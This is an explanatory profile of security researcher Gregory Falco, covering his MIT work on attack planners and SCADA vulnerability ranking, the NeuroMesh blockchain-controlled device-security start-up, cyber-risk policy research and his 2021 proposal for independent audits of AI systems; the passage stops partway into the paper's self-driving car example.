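# Gregory Falco's career, from infrastructure security at MIT to engineering at Cornell

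## Who is Gregory Falco, and what did he study at MIT?

Gregory Falco is an American security researcher and an assistant professor at Cornell University, where he works on keeping satellites, drones and other aerospace systems running during cyberattacks. People in AI governance are more likely to know him as the first author of a 2021 paper, "Governing AI safety through independent audits". He came to both subjects from work on city infrastructure, having written his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on cyberattacks against power grids, water networks and transport.

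Falco earned a bachelor's degree from Cornell's School of Hotel Administration in 2010 and a master's in sustainability management from Columbia University in 2012, then worked for the consulting company Accenture. He probably started at MIT in 2015, since a September 2017 MIT News profile, *Gregory Falco*, described him as entering his third and final year. He received his doctorate in 2018, according to MIT's library record of his dissertation, *Cybersecurity for urban critical infrastructure*. He then did postdoctoral work at MIT and Stanford, became an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University in 2021, and took his post at Cornell in 2023. The dates before and after MIT are less firm. An official biography published in April 2026 by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, *Dr. Gregory Falco, Aerospace Engineering Professor, Cornell University*,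 lists the same three degrees and both professorships but gives no years.

### Infrastructure and the computers that run it

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society depends on, such as power grids, water networks, transport and hospitals. Much of it runs on industrial control systems, the computers and switches that operate physical equipment. Their basic component is the programmable logic controller, a small computer that opens a valve or starts a pump. Engineers call these systems "operational technology" to distinguish them from the information technology used in offices. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a tutorial on defending such systems, uses this term.

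SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition, is a type of industrial control system that monitors and commands equipment from a distance. *IIoT Cybersecurity Risk Modeling for SCADA Systems* (Falco, Caldera and Shrobe, 2018), which became part of the dissertation, reported that about 80% of American utilities used SCADA. Because the distances are long, signals often travel over telephone lines or other companies' networks, and a device tends to report only when a reading changes. An engineer monitors the system from a console, typically an ordinary Windows PC with the usual Windows problems. An intruder who can alter the readings on that console can make a failing system look healthy to the engineer.

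The internet of things (IoT) is a wider category that covers everyday and industrial devices connected to a network, such as a washing machine with a phone app or an automatic switch in a subway. Billions of these devices have too little memory and processing power for ordinary security software, and a hacker who gets into one may be able to reach others on the same network.

Attackers were already targeting infrastructure when Falco began his work. In 2015 they compromised several power substations in Ukraine, causing rolling outages that affected 225,000 people. Falco also pointed to Iranian hackers who had interfered with the controls of a small dam in Rye Brook, New York. Controllers of this kind are still targets. TechRadar reported that in August 2026 US federal agencies warned of AI-generated malware aimed at Siemens controllers in the energy, water and agriculture industries.

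### Selling smart cities

Falco came to security from the sales side. He told Wolverton in *Becoming a Space Computer Hacker* (2024), a profile for MIT's alumni association, that he had thought about business school but picked hotel school because it sounded more fun. After Columbia he went to Accenture and worked on "smart cities", which build sensors and networked controls into their streets, pipes and power lines. Biographies differ on whether he founded that practice, co-founded it or rose to lead it. According to MIT News, he founded the division, while Wolverton writes that he eventually became head of the company's smart cities efforts.

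Falco's job was to tell officials around the world how much the IoT could do for them. Some of them asked whether it was secure. Accenture's security staff told him there was no problem, but when he checked for himself, he recalled to MIT News, "there was nothing going on there." This is his own account, given some years later, but the technical point behind it is not in dispute. CISA's *The Future of Smart Cities*, a US government assessment, describes how connecting physical systems to networks brings efficiency and convenience but also gives attackers more places to start.

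At MIT, Falco turned the officials' question into a research project. His dissertation covers three tasks for a city: working out how an attacker could get in, deciding which weaknesses to deal with first, and responding in ways that don't depend on better software. The work on each task became a journal article.

### The attack planner

Security specialists have long drawn attack trees, diagrams with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. Drawing one by hand is slow, and two specialists may well draw different trees for the same system. An attack planner is an AI program that generates the tree from a description of the system and a set of rules.

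A rule in such a program has roughly this form: if an attacker has one kind of access and the target device has a certain property, the attacker can gain another kind of access. The planner chains rules together until it reaches the goal, then searches for other chains that also reach it. This is an older kind of AI than the chatbots of the 2020s, and it works by searching through rules that people have written down.

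Falco mainly contributed the rules, which he drew from established cybersecurity typologies (catalogs of known kinds of attack). He demonstrated the method on a city's closed-circuit television (CCTV) security system. *IEEE Access* published the work in 2018 as *A Master Attack Methodology for an AI-Based Automated Attack Planner*. The program seems to have come from the group around Howard Shrobe, a principal research scientist at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Nguyen extended "Dr. Howard Shrobe's Attack Planner" in a 2020 MIT thesis, *Automated attack tree generation and evaluation*. Carlos Caldera, Falco's co-author on SCADA risk, also wrote his thesis, *Towards an automated attack tree generator for the IoT*, under Shrobe.

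Falco counts hundreds of attack permutations for a single system and thousands for a city. The best argument for automating the job is that thousands of branches are too many for city employees to write out by hand. MIT CSAIL's project page, *Automated Attack Tree Generation for Critical Infrastructure*, also argues for automation on the grounds of speed and scale.

Falco also wrote that cities could use the method to find "all possible approaches" open to a hacker, which is an overstatement. A planner can find only the attacks that follow from its rules and its description of the system. It will miss any route that depends on a new technique nobody has written a rule for, or on a forgotten modem missing from the city's inventory. Nguyen's description implies the same limit, because the planner generates its trees from known tactics and techniques. The demonstration also covered only one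 CCTV system, so it can't show how well the rules would work for a water network.

### Which weakness first?

A list of several hundred routes is not much use to a utility with a small staff. The utility cannot patch every weakness, because SCADA systems have to run at all times and vendors give little guidance on how a patch might affect them. Falco and colleagues wanted a way to rank the weaknesses using data.

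They relied on three public reference systems. The first catalogs individual software flaws, each with its own number. The second sorts those flaws into types of weakness, such as "buffer overflow", where a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. The third, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates each flaw for exploitability (how easily an attacker could use it) and impact (how much damage would follow), then combines the two into an overall score. Earlier researchers had found that these ratings poorly predicted which flaws attackers actually exploit.

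The team searched two databases for flaws whose descriptions mentioned SCADA. It found 592 entries only in the database kept by the research organization MITRE and 31 only in the Department of Homeland Security's. After merging the results and dropping 57 flaws with no assigned type, the team had 828. A program then searched three public collections for exploits, meaning working code that takes advantage of a flaw, and found 52, covering 44 of the flaws. For comparison, the team drew a random sample of the same size from software unrelated to SCADA.

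Buffer overflows accounted for 202 of the 828 flaws (24.4%) and 32 of the 52 exploits (61.5%). The paper lists those 32 exploits once as "out-of-bounds read", a related type, apparently by mistake. In other software, cross-site scripting was the most common flaw and SQL injection was the most exploited. Both typically affect websites and databases.

To compare SCADA with other software across all types at once, the team used cosine similarity. Write each group's percentages as a list of numbers, a for SCADA and b for the rest. The similarity is then

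(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

that is, the two lists multiplied entry by entry and summed, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. Identical proportions give 1 and lists with nothing in common give 0. For flaws the result was 0.860, for exploits 0.408. So the two kinds of software have much the same weaknesses, but people write exploits for different ones. The authors set the bar for "similar" at 0.5 and equated it with an angle of 45 degrees. A cosine of 0.5 is really 60 degrees, and 45 degrees would put the bar at about 0.71. The conclusion survives either way, since 0.860 clears both bars and 0.408 clears neither.

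The boldest result came from regression, which fits an equation that predicts one quantity from others. Here, the equation was meant to predict how many exploits each type of weakness had attracted. Adjusted R² measures how much of the variation such an equation accounts for, with a penalty for every added variable.

| Software | Variables used to predict exploits | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|
| Non-SCADA | Number of flaws, overall CVSS score, exploitability, impact | 0.098 |
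| SCADA | Overall CVSS score alone | −0.074 |
| SCADA | Number of flaws, exploitability, impact | 0.924 |

Falco and colleagues concluded that the exploitability and impact ratings correlate with exploits in SCADA software, but that the CVSS formula obscures this relationship by combining them. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than 0.924 suggests. The equation that worked also includes the number of flaws of each type, and types with more flaws have more opportunities to be exploited. One type, buffer overflow, accounts for well over half of the exploits, and a single extreme point can make almost any line look like a good fit. The researchers also fitted the equation to existing exploits and did not test whether it would predict new ones.

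"Exploited" also has a narrow meaning here, because the 52 exploits are published code, not recorded attacks. The researchers acknowledge that they did not search forums or the code-sharing site GitHub, and that the ranking would need yearly updates.

The ranking is deliberately simple. The authors listed the top five weakness types by number of flaws, number of exploits, exploitability and impact. First place on a list earns five points and fifth place earns one, so a type that led all four lists would score 20. Buffer overflow ranked first, followed by improper input validation (software that accepts commands or values without checking them) and information exposure, such as a leaked or default password. Information exposure only narrowly beat the next type. The authors justified its place by arguing that code databases miss it, because an attacker can trick an operator into revealing a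 password without using a published exploit.

Suppose a planner finds 400 routes into a water utility's pumping system, and the utility's engineers mark each route with the weakness it relies on. Say 150 need a buffer overflow, 90 need unchecked input, 70 need exposed information, and 90 need something else. These numbers are invented, and real routes would often rely on more than one weakness. Following the ranking, the engineers start with the buffer overflows. A route fails if any step it needs fails, so removing that one weakness closes 150 routes, and fixing the next two types leaves 90.

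For buffer overflows, the authors recommend writing future systems in Rust, a programming language that prevents most such memory errors. For unchecked input, they recommend software that accepts only a short list of expected values. Information exposure is harder to prevent because people cause much of it, so the authors suggest dividing up the data so that one stolen password exposes only one part. A utility with old equipment can't do much about buffer overflows until it buys replacements.

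Somebody has to do the marking, since the planner produces routes and the risk model ranks types of weakness. Nguyen's 2020 thesis partly joined the two kinds of information by connecting Shrobe's planner to the public catalogs of flaws and attack techniques. The ranking also describes SCADA software in general, so a utility that cares more about a contaminated reservoir than a stopped pump would want different weights, which the model allows.

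### Talking to the attacker

The remaining part of the dissertation involves no software. Social engineering is a hacking method that manipulates people instead of machines, such as an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. Falco proposed that victims use it against their attackers, and named the approach "defensive social engineering". One of its tools is cyber negotiation, a set of steps for infrastructure operators to take before, during and after an attack. The obvious use is in ransomware attacks, where an attacker locks up an organization's data and demands payment, which starts a negotiation of some kind whether or not the victim has prepared for it.

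The preparation matters because a utility whose screens are locked is in a poor position to start deciding who may speak for it, what it could do without for a week, or what it will do if talks fail. During the attack, the operator works from those decisions and tries to limit the damage. The advice for afterward is to learn from the incident openly and not hide it. The underlying view is that attacks will happen and do some damage, and that a city can often reduce that damage without buying expensive technology.

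Falco, Noriega and Susskind developed the idea in *Cyber negotiation* (2019), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Their evidence came from interviews with people who run urban critical infrastructure, some of whom also reviewed the manuscript. Interviews are a reasonable way to learn what operators face and would be willing to try, but they can't show that utilities that negotiate this way lose less than those that don't. This proposal has the least measurement behind it of the three in the dissertation.

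### Susskind, Shrobe and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

Falco's adviser, Lawrence Susskind, influenced the negotiation work. Susskind is a professor of environmental and urban planning at MIT and co-founded the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School. An MIT group under his guidance later developed a role-playing exercise called Save Fairport. The Program on Negotiation's *Planning for Cyber Defense of Critical Urban Infrastructure* recommends the exercise to students and city managers who have to weigh cyber defense against a limited budget. Alicia Noriega, the second author on the negotiation paper, had trained at MIT in urban planning and energy policy.

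Shrobe provided the computer science expertise, working with Falco on which control-system flaws attackers could exploit, and the attack planner developed around his work. Falco also attended an international competition at MIT with the research group Shrobe led. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the California center that builds and operates robotic spacecraft, had a booth there, and someone asked Falco whether he would like to try hacking a space system instead of the electric grid. "That's what changed my trajectory," he told Wolverton.

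By September 2017 he had a contract with JPL to build an automated attack generator for NASA's own systems. It applied the idea behind his planner for city cameras to spacecraft and their ground equipment. Wolverton writes that JPL later funded his doctoral research and judged parts of the results too sensitive to publish, so the public papers are an incomplete record of his work. For other funding, the SCADA paper credits Lockheed Martin and a CSAIL security program, and the US government's record of the planner paper lists a National Science Foundation award. The commission's 2026 biography still describes him as a visiting scientist at JPL.

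### A planning degree in cybersecurity

Falco's PhD is from MIT's Department of Urban Studies and Planning, and MIT's record lists the subject as "Urban Studies and Planning". But the author's note to the negotiation paper, published a year later, describes his doctorate as one in "Cybersecurity, Urban Science and Infrastructure Management", and shorter biographies often cut that to cybersecurity.

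The longer label describes what he worked on. Falco told Wolverton that he belonged to the planning department, did his research in electrical engineering and computer science, and applied it with MIT's business school. He said this was because the security of industrial control systems was then "an undefined area of study". All three authors give CSAIL as their address on the SCADA paper. Falco called the combination of computer science and planning "urban science" in his dissertation. The planning department was a reasonable place for this work, since his intended readers were the people who run cities. While still a student, he was also trying to sell them protection through NeuroMesh, a start-up he co-founded in 2016.

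## What was NeuroMesh, and what became of it?

NeuroMesh made security software for connected devices too small to run the ordinary kind. An antivirus program compares files with a library of known malware, which can take up gigabytes, far more than a smart meter can store. Updates were also a problem, since many industrial devices can't go offline. The founders wrote in MIT $100K's *NeuroMesh*, a company profile for a 2017 start-up competition, that the software on many older systems "has never been touched".

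Malware can still infect these devices because it is tiny. A hacker who infects enough of them has a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. In October 2016, a botnet that included baby monitors and video recorders attacked Dyn, a company that managed internet traffic for Twitter and Reddit, and major websites went offline. Falco had met Caleb Li, an MBA student, that fall in a venture course at the MIT Media Lab. The two wondered why hackers were better at running software on these devices than their manufacturers were.

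The founders copied a method that hackers use. A botnet program often removes any other malware it finds on a device, so that it doesn't have to share the processing power, and then blocks new malware. NeuroMesh's program, which the founders called a "vaccine", would do the same for the device's owner.

A botnet's operator usually sends orders from a single command-and-control server. Defenders who take down that server leave the botnet powerless, according to *IoT Botnet*, an explainer from the security company Trend Micro. A friendly botnet run the same way would be just as vulnerable, so Falco and Li decided to send their orders through Bitcoin.

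### From the device to the blockchain and back

A blockchain is a shared record copied across many computers. New entries go in as batches called blocks, each tied to the one before it. Nobody can change an old entry without changing every later block and getting most of the network to accept the change. The digital currency Bitcoin uses a blockchain to record payments, and a payment can carry a little extra data in a field called OP_RETURN. NeuroMesh used this field for commands. People had already used it for slogans and, according to CoinDesk's *This Bitcoin Botnet is Vying to Be Future of Secure IoT* (2017), for the text of a papal encyclical.

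The company's US patent, *Methods, apparatus, and systems for controlling internet-connected devices having embedded systems* (Falco, Li and colleagues, 2020), describes the design. NeuroNode, the program on the device, takes up 300 kilobytes or less in its smallest version and about 1.5 megabytes at most. It has the same privileges as the kernel, the core of the operating system. A manufacturer can build it in, or someone can add it while the device is running. One installation method closely imitates malware. NeuroNode searches a range of network addresses for devices and logs in to them with passwords the manufacturer has supplied.

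NeuroNode first compares the programs running on the device with a built-in list of malware signatures and kills any that match. It puts the rest on an approved list, and from then on it kills any program not on that list. This suits a device with one job, such as a security camera, which runs the same few programs every day. But NeuroNode would presumably also approve any malware already on the camera that matched none of the signatures.

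The rest of the system keeps the device's instructions up to date. For a camera, it would work like this:

1. NeuroNode logs the camera's network traffic and sends the same log to three "rendezvous" servers, which could be rented from Amazon. It encrypts the transfers with keys that can change every 90 seconds.
2. Each rendezvous server sends a hash of the log to NeuroCloud, the company's management server. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data, and altering the log would alter the hash.
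3. NeuroCloud compares the three hashes. If at least two match, it fetches the log from one of the matching servers. If all three differ, it discards the data.
4. Machine-learning software on NeuroCloud searches the log for abnormal behavior. Say it finds that a malicious address has been contacting the camera. NeuroCloud then writes a command to block that address.
5. NeuroCloud makes a Bitcoin payment from one of its own wallets to another, with the command in the OP_RETURN field.
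6. The camera looks up payments to that wallet, reads the command and blocks the address. Its normal software keeps running throughout.

The founders had good reasons to think this channel would be hard to take over. The camera never takes orders directly from NeuroCloud, so the commands it receives don't reveal the server's location. An attacker can't switch off all of the thousands of computers that hold the Bitcoin record. Forging a command should require the private key that authorizes payments from the company's wallet. In *IoT Endpoint Vulnerability*, a summary of related research, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan similarly argues that a hacker couldn't pose as the device's authorized source of updates.

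### The "unhackable botnet"

The founders described the product as an "unhackable botnet". When CoinDesk asked about this in March 2017, Li based the claim on Bitcoin, which is only one part of the system: "We call it 'unhackable' because to date, the bitcoin blockchain hasn't been hacked."

Falco's answer was that there was no central server to shut down. This is true of how commands are delivered, but NeuroCloud is still a central server that writes the commands and holds the wallets. If attackers knocked it offline, the devices could go on enforcing their last instructions. But attackers who broke into it could send their own orders to every device, and the blockchain would deliver them as reliably as the company's. The company could post a correction, but the attackers could then post new orders.

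Michael Siegel, an MIT researcher who advised the project, called the system "extremely secure" but said somebody has to control the passwords, and "that person could always do something stupid."

CoinDesk also asked Roman Sinayev, who designed anti-malware systems at Juniper Networks and had not seen NeuroMesh's software. He thought the channel would be secure if the code contained no exploitable errors. That is a lot to assume of a program with kernel privileges, because a flaw could give an attacker control of the whole device. Sinayev also noted that a file-sharing network such as BitTorrent, or messages hidden in public pictures, could hide the source of commands without a blockchain. He recommended an independent audit once the product was finished, and in 2021 Falco and his co-authors would recommend independent audits for AI. No audit results for NeuroMesh seem to be public.

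The devices with the least memory, which most needed a product like this, also got a weaker check on payments. The larger version of NeuroNode contains a simple Bitcoin wallet that can check for itself whether a payment is in the blockchain, but the 300-kilobyte version doesn't have room for one. In the design that Falco and colleagues patented, the smaller version can instead query at least three public websites that display Bitcoin transactions and accept the majority answer. Someone who could falsify two answers out of three might get a false command accepted without interacting with the Bitcoin network.

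The design offered a way to keep sending updates when an attacker was trying to block them, but calling it "unhackable" was marketing. The method was not new either. The patent's reference list includes a 2015 paper on using Bitcoin to run botnets, and Falco told CoinDesk that only the commercial use was new, since well-meaning security researchers had already used similar methods to close holes in systems.

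### Founders, prizes and customers

All six inventors named on the patent were on the company's team in 2017. Falco led the technology. Li, who had worked on IoT investments at Samsung and the chip designer ARM, handled corporate development. Pavel Fedorov led the blockchain engineering, and Carlos Caldera, Falco's co-author on SCADA risk, was the lead software engineer. Kelly Jackson came from Cisco to manage the product, and Rahul Arora, an electric grid specialist, looked for business.

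Two biographies name different people as CEO of NeuroMesh. *Caleb Li*, an author biography on Quartz, lists Li as co-founder and CEO. A University of Illinois biography of Falco, written while he was a postdoc at MIT, gives Falco the same title. Li may have held the post first and Falco later, but neither biography gives dates.

NeuroMesh did well in student competitions. MIT News reported that it placed second in MIT's $100K Accelerate contest, where Falco showed how the product could protect a baby monitor, then finished in the top eight of the larger $100K Launch. It also made the shortlist for the Atos IT Challenge, run by a French technology company. In 2018, *Forbes* put Falco on its 30 Under 30 list for enterprise technology. Judges at such events mostly see a pitch and a demonstration, so the prizes are better evidence of a promising business idea than of secure software.

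Selling the product was harder. The founders told MIT $100K that device manufacturers were complacent about security, and that legal complications and the threat of product recalls slowed sales. Manufacturers also had some reason to hesitate before giving a start-up's program complete control of their devices. The founders reported pilots with energy and medical device companies, and said the Spanish utility Iberdrola had engaged them to work on its industrial systems and with its device suppliers. These are the company's own statements from 2017, and they include no results.

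### The Energy Department project

By September 2017 NeuroMesh was also developing its technology with help from a US Department of Energy grant. Falco worked on this with Siegel and Stuart Madnick, a professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management who directed a research consortium on infrastructure security. According to MIT Sloan, Madnick's consortium was to receive $3.5 million from the department through the Cyber Resilient Energy Delivery Consortium (CREDC), a group of universities and national laboratories led by the University of Illinois. The amount for Falco's project is unclear, and the money probably went to the university, not the company.

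CREDC's *Evaluating Effectiveness of an Embedded System Endpoint Security Technology on EDS OT* (2018), a fact sheet on the project, doesn't name NeuroMesh, but it lists Falco as a researcher and explains the problem in nearly the same words as the company's competition profile. The plan was to adapt a security technology designed for business IoT devices for use in the power industry. Siemens and Schneider Electric were the industry partners. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA), which represents member-owned utilities, had a system for collecting and analyzing data from devices. NRECA's system would recommend a fix, and the MIT software would apply it on the device.

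The researchers then rebuilt much of the design. In *Evaluating effectiveness of an embedded system endpoint security technology*, a master's thesis supervised by Siegel, Chu (2018) worked on a neural network to detect abnormal traffic at the command server. In *Evaluating Effectiveness of an Embedded System Endpoint Security Technology on EDS*, Siegel, Falco and colleagues replaced Bitcoin with Ethereum, another public blockchain. They sent a router its list of approved programs and addresses over an Ethereum test network, where the currency has no real value. This showed that the channel works, but attackers had little reason to interfere with it.

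In *Cyber Physical IoT Device Management Using a Lightweight Agent*, Maloney, Reilly and colleagues measured how quickly a program of this kind could react. Their 1.4-megabyte agent, which they modeled on a botnet, checked once a second for programs missing from its approved list. They installed it on two small routers with different processors, ARM and MIPS, both common in IoT devices. They then used a script to launch between 5 and 50 unapproved programs at once and timed how long the agent took to kill them all. They ran each test ten times.

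| Unapproved programs | ARM router, average seconds | MIPS router, average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 1.39 |

The times given in the text for 50 programs, 0.4 and 1.13 seconds, are the fastest of ten runs, but the averages are still good. Each figure includes the wait for the next check, and going from 5 programs to 50 only about doubled the time on the slower router. The agent used about 175 kilobytes of memory on one router and 110 on the other. By comparison, an earlier program called IoTProtect checked once a minute by default, and checking more often than every 30 seconds noticeably slowed the device.

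The tests showed that security software can fit on a small device and react quickly, which was the problem NeuroMesh set out to solve. They are less informative about a real attack, because the script's programs did not resist the agent. Real malware might try to kill the agent first, and a second is long enough to do some damage. Maloney and colleagues also left the blockchain connection for future work, so their results do not test the "unhackable" claim. They called their agent a "friendly botnet" and cited a 2019 conference paper on NeuroMesh, by the same six people as the patent, as evidence that the approach is valuable. Falco is an author of both papers.

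The Department of Energy is more confident about the outcome. In *Evaluating Effectiveness of an Embedded System Endpoint Security Technology* (2021), it says the tool lets every industrial IoT device across NRECA's member utilities carry out security recommendations rapidly, whatever the device's hardware. It doesn't say how many utilities or devices use the tool, so this probably describes what the tool could do. Falco kept working on the idea with his MIT colleagues. In Maloney, Falco and Siegel's *Cyber-Physical System Security Automation through Blockchain Remediation and Execution (SABRE)*, they turned to automating routine security jobs such as patching. He later returned to blockchains in work on spacecraft.

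### Did Meta buy it?

No known company announcement or founder's biography confirms the claim that Meta, the owner of Facebook, acquired NeuroMesh in 2022. The source cited for the claim is the *Forbes* list, which came out four years earlier.

The patent doesn't show whether NeuroMesh was sold. The US patent office granted it to NeuroMesh, Inc. in May 2020, three years after the first filing, and a copy of the record from August 2024 still listed the company as the owner. But the copy may only repeat the details from the grant, and a buyer that took over the whole company could have left the patent in its name. The sale is unconfirmed, and it isn't clear whether NeuroMesh is still in business.

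## How did he come to write about AI governance?

Falco moved to Stanford while NeuroMesh was still waiting for its patent, and his work there was more about policy than products. He studied cyber risk, the likelihood and cost of harm when digital systems fail or are attacked. He seems to have moved from cyber risk to AI governance through workshops on autonomous machines in 2020 and a job at Johns Hopkins in 2021. Author lists and an attendance table document most of these steps, but he doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he made the move.

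### Cyber risk at Stanford

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's staff list, *People*, lists Falco as a cybersecurity postdoctoral fellow in the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. The program's director, Andrew Grotto, had run cybersecurity policy at the White House's National Security Council.

In *Cyber risk research impeded by disciplinary barriers* (*Science*, 2019), Falco, Eling and colleagues argued that no academic field can study cyber risk alone. A computer scientist can work out how an attacker might black out a city, but it takes economics, law and behavioral science to estimate what the blackout would cost, determine who would be liable and predict how the utility's staff would react.

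Researchers in these fields didn't agree on what they were studying. On the team behind *A Research Agenda for Cyber Risk and Cyber Insurance* (2019), the statisticians defined cyber risk as the study of how likely an attack is, while the political scientists defined it as the study of international security in the face of digital threats. The paper was a forerunner to the article, and Falco was its lead author too.

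Organizations have a similar problem with their records. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center interview *The Secret to Advancing the Science of Cyber Risk*, Falco said that some organizations count a "cyber event" whenever somebody pings their network (sends it a short test message), while others count one only after publicly disclosing a break-in. So one company might report thousands of events a year and another might report two, and nobody could tell from those numbers which was safer.

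Falco and his co-authors based their proposed model on the classical risk-management process, in which an organization identifies its risks, measures them, and decides what to do about them. They adapted the process into six areas of research, and for each they listed the main questions, the knowledge gaps, and the fields that could collaborate. Falco didn't expect researchers to team up without encouragement, so he wanted funders such as the National Science Foundation to state a preference for cross-disciplinary projects.

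The article is a Policy Forum, a short argument for a research program, so it doesn't test whether mixed teams produce better results. Some of its authors also had a commercial interest in the subject. Six of the 19 worked for insurers, or for companies and associations that serve them, and insurers can't price cyber policies well without comparable data. One of the six was from RMS, which sells cyber risk models to insurers and recommended the article to its readers (RMS, 2019).

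The second author, Martin Eling, is an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. He later co-wrote the AI audit paper. Both that paper and the *Science* article have an author from the reinsurance company Swiss Re. The audit paper gives insurers a large role, an idea that may well have come from this group.

### What should a board of directors do?

Falco's next project, Cyber Crossroads (2021), was about company boards. He was principal investigator of this research collaborative, which interviewed leaders from 56 organizations and proposed a "Cyber Standard of Care". Shrobe and Susskind, from his time at MIT, are on its list of authors and reviewers.

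Cyber Crossroads modeled its standard for companies on medicine. When a patient dies, a court considers not only whether the treatment worked but also whether the doctor made a reasonable decision in the circumstances. The group wanted to judge companies the same way after a cyberattack, by whether they had followed a sound process. It drew its standard from four court cases, although one, *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, was about a bank's credit reference rather than medicine.

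The sample process runs every quarter. Each department picks a "security champion" and lists its activities that could create cyber risk, such as launching an app or taking on a new supplier. The champions then meet as a council with the chief information security officer, decide which risks matter most, and assign someone to be responsible for each action. The board approves the plan and reviews the results at the end of the quarter.

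Of the executives interviewed, 96% supported having such a council. That shows the idea is popular, but not that it prevents losses. Insurers including AIG and Tokio Marine sponsored the project and gave it "directional guidance", though Cyber Crossroads says they took no part in the research. In 2022 Falco also published a book, *Confronting Cyber Risk*, with Eric Rosenbach of Harvard.

By then, Falco was writing about how to hold an organization responsible for technology that nobody can make completely safe. None of this work was about AI, but the AI paper later took up the same problem.

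### The assured autonomy workshops

Assured autonomy is the effort to show that a system acting without constant human control is safe, secure and reliable. The Computing Community Consortium, which helps American computer scientists set research priorities, held three workshops on it in 2019 and 2020. The audit paper thanks the participants for "their ideas, inspiration and discussion", which makes the workshops the best-documented step between Falco's earlier work and AI governance.

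*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report on the series, lists Falco under MIT as attending the second and third workshops but not the first. The second took place in Phoenix in February 2020, and the third was online in July. The Phoenix workshop included a panel on ethics, policy and societal impacts. Seven of Falco's future co-authors also attended it: Julia Badger, Anton Dahbura, David Danks, Alwyn Goodloe, Cara LaPointe, Ashley Llorens and Ben Shneiderman. Including Falco, eight of the paper's 20 authors were there.

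Howard Shrobe and Llorens helped organize the series. Falco had worked on Shrobe's attack planner at MIT, so Shrobe may have brought him in, but that is a guess.

The workshop report also contains an early version of the audit idea. Its list of jobs for governing bodies includes third-party oversight of how companies develop and deploy autonomous systems, and "setting audit criteria and reporting requirements". It warns that systems which keep learning will be hard to audit. These few lines in a long report don't describe how an audit would work.

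ForHumanity, a non-profit that promotes audits of AI, is the other likely source. Its executive director, Ryan Carrier, co-wrote the paper, and ForHumanity lists Falco as its fellow for cybersecurity and audit. Shneiderman was a fellow too. Carrier may have supplied the comparison with financial auditing, but the paper doesn't record who contributed what. In the paper's disclosures, Falco also reported consulting for the World Bank Group on regulating autonomous vehicles, so by 2021 he was already advising on rules for at least one kind of AI system.

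### Johns Hopkins

In October 2020 Johns Hopkins announced that Falco would join its Department of Civil and Systems Engineering. He also had a post at the university's new Institute for Assured Autonomy, whose co-directors, Dahbura and LaPointe, had been in Phoenix with him eight months earlier. There is no record of whether they recruited him in Phoenix.

*The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* (LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues, 2021) describes an institute with $30 million from the university and three areas of work: the technology itself, policy and governance, and how autonomous machines interact with people, older equipment and each other. The first ten projects included software to keep AI-run city infrastructure within safe limits and a framework for writing self-driving car policy alongside the technology.

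This was a natural place for someone who had started with smart cities. Governance was also part of his employer's purpose, unlike in his computer security work at MIT. But AI governance was never his whole job there. According to a 2021 speaker biography from the SmallSat Show, a satellite industry conference, his lab worked on assured autonomy, the cybersecurity of space systems, space habitation and future satellites.

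### The audit paper

Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues published their proposal, *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, in 2021. In an independent audit, an outside party examines whether a system and its maker meet set requirements. Besides the people from Phoenix, the authors included a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, Iceland's chief cybersecurity adviser and the official leading Singapore's AI governance framework.

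The paper covers "highly automated systems", which analyze data, make a decision and act on it automatically, with serious consequences for people. Its main examples are self-driving cars, medical devices and automated trading. It was written before ChatGPT existed and doesn't discuss general-purpose chatbots.

The authors complained that AI had many ethical principles but little enforcement. They cited a survey of 84 sets of principles, 73 of which called for transparency. An engineer can agree that AI should be transparent and still not know what to build. The authors therefore proposed Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS, pronounced "eyes"), based on three "AAA principles": assessments, an audit trail and adherence.

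Developers do the assessments before anyone uses the system. They list the ways it could hurt people, including people who never chose to use it, and explain how they will reduce each risk. If the system keeps learning, they have to keep the assessment current, because assumptions that were right at launch may become wrong.

The audit trail is a record of what the system did, modeled on the flight data recorder, the "black box" that investigators recover after a plane crash. A medical device might log every keypress with the time and its sensor readings. The authors wanted companies to put anonymous records of accidents and near misses in a public database. That would go further than American aviation, where airlines report incidents voluntarily and the public sees only some of the combined analysis. They also pointed out that a recorder is not much use without trained investigators to interview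 witnesses and interpret the data.

Adherence means following local and industry rules. A robot in an assisted-living home might have to meet both a city's privacy rules and national health regulations. The authors proposed a national oversight board for each industry, with local chapters. They also suggested a stricter option, in which the local network would enforce the rules on every machine connected to it. This option is a little like NeuroMesh and has a similar weakness if an attacker takes over the network.

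### Pass or fail

An auditor under the scheme would check rules with only two possible results, compliant or non-compliant. For example, any competent auditor could check a hypothetical rule that a delivery robot must keep its sensor logs for 30 days. A rule that the robot must be safe around children would be much harder to check, because somebody would first have to decide what counts as safe and how to measure it.

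The biggest gap in the proposal is the lack of minimum specifications for highly automated systems, the equivalent of a building code. The authors acknowledged that nobody had yet developed them. Topcu and colleagues had gone further, saying it was unclear how anyone could establish the specifications for certifying an autonomous system. Until such specifications exist, a pass-or-fail audit will tend to cover what is easy to check, such as whether the company has the right documents. Cyber Crossroads had wanted to avoid this, and said its standard should not be "yet another technical checklist".

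The authors answered that it had been done in accounting. They wrote that US accounting principles came into force in 1973, that the Securities and Exchange Commission made public companies adopt them within 18 months, and that people now trust audited accounts. The change took longer than this suggests. The current accounting standards board dates from 1973, but US law had required public companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. Accountants had decades of practice before the system the authors admired was in place, while AI auditors had almost none.

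### The car with a flat tire

The paper's most useful example is a self-driving car that gets a flat tire. A local garage repairs it, but the repair throws off the car's sensors and the car crashes. It is then unclear who should pay.

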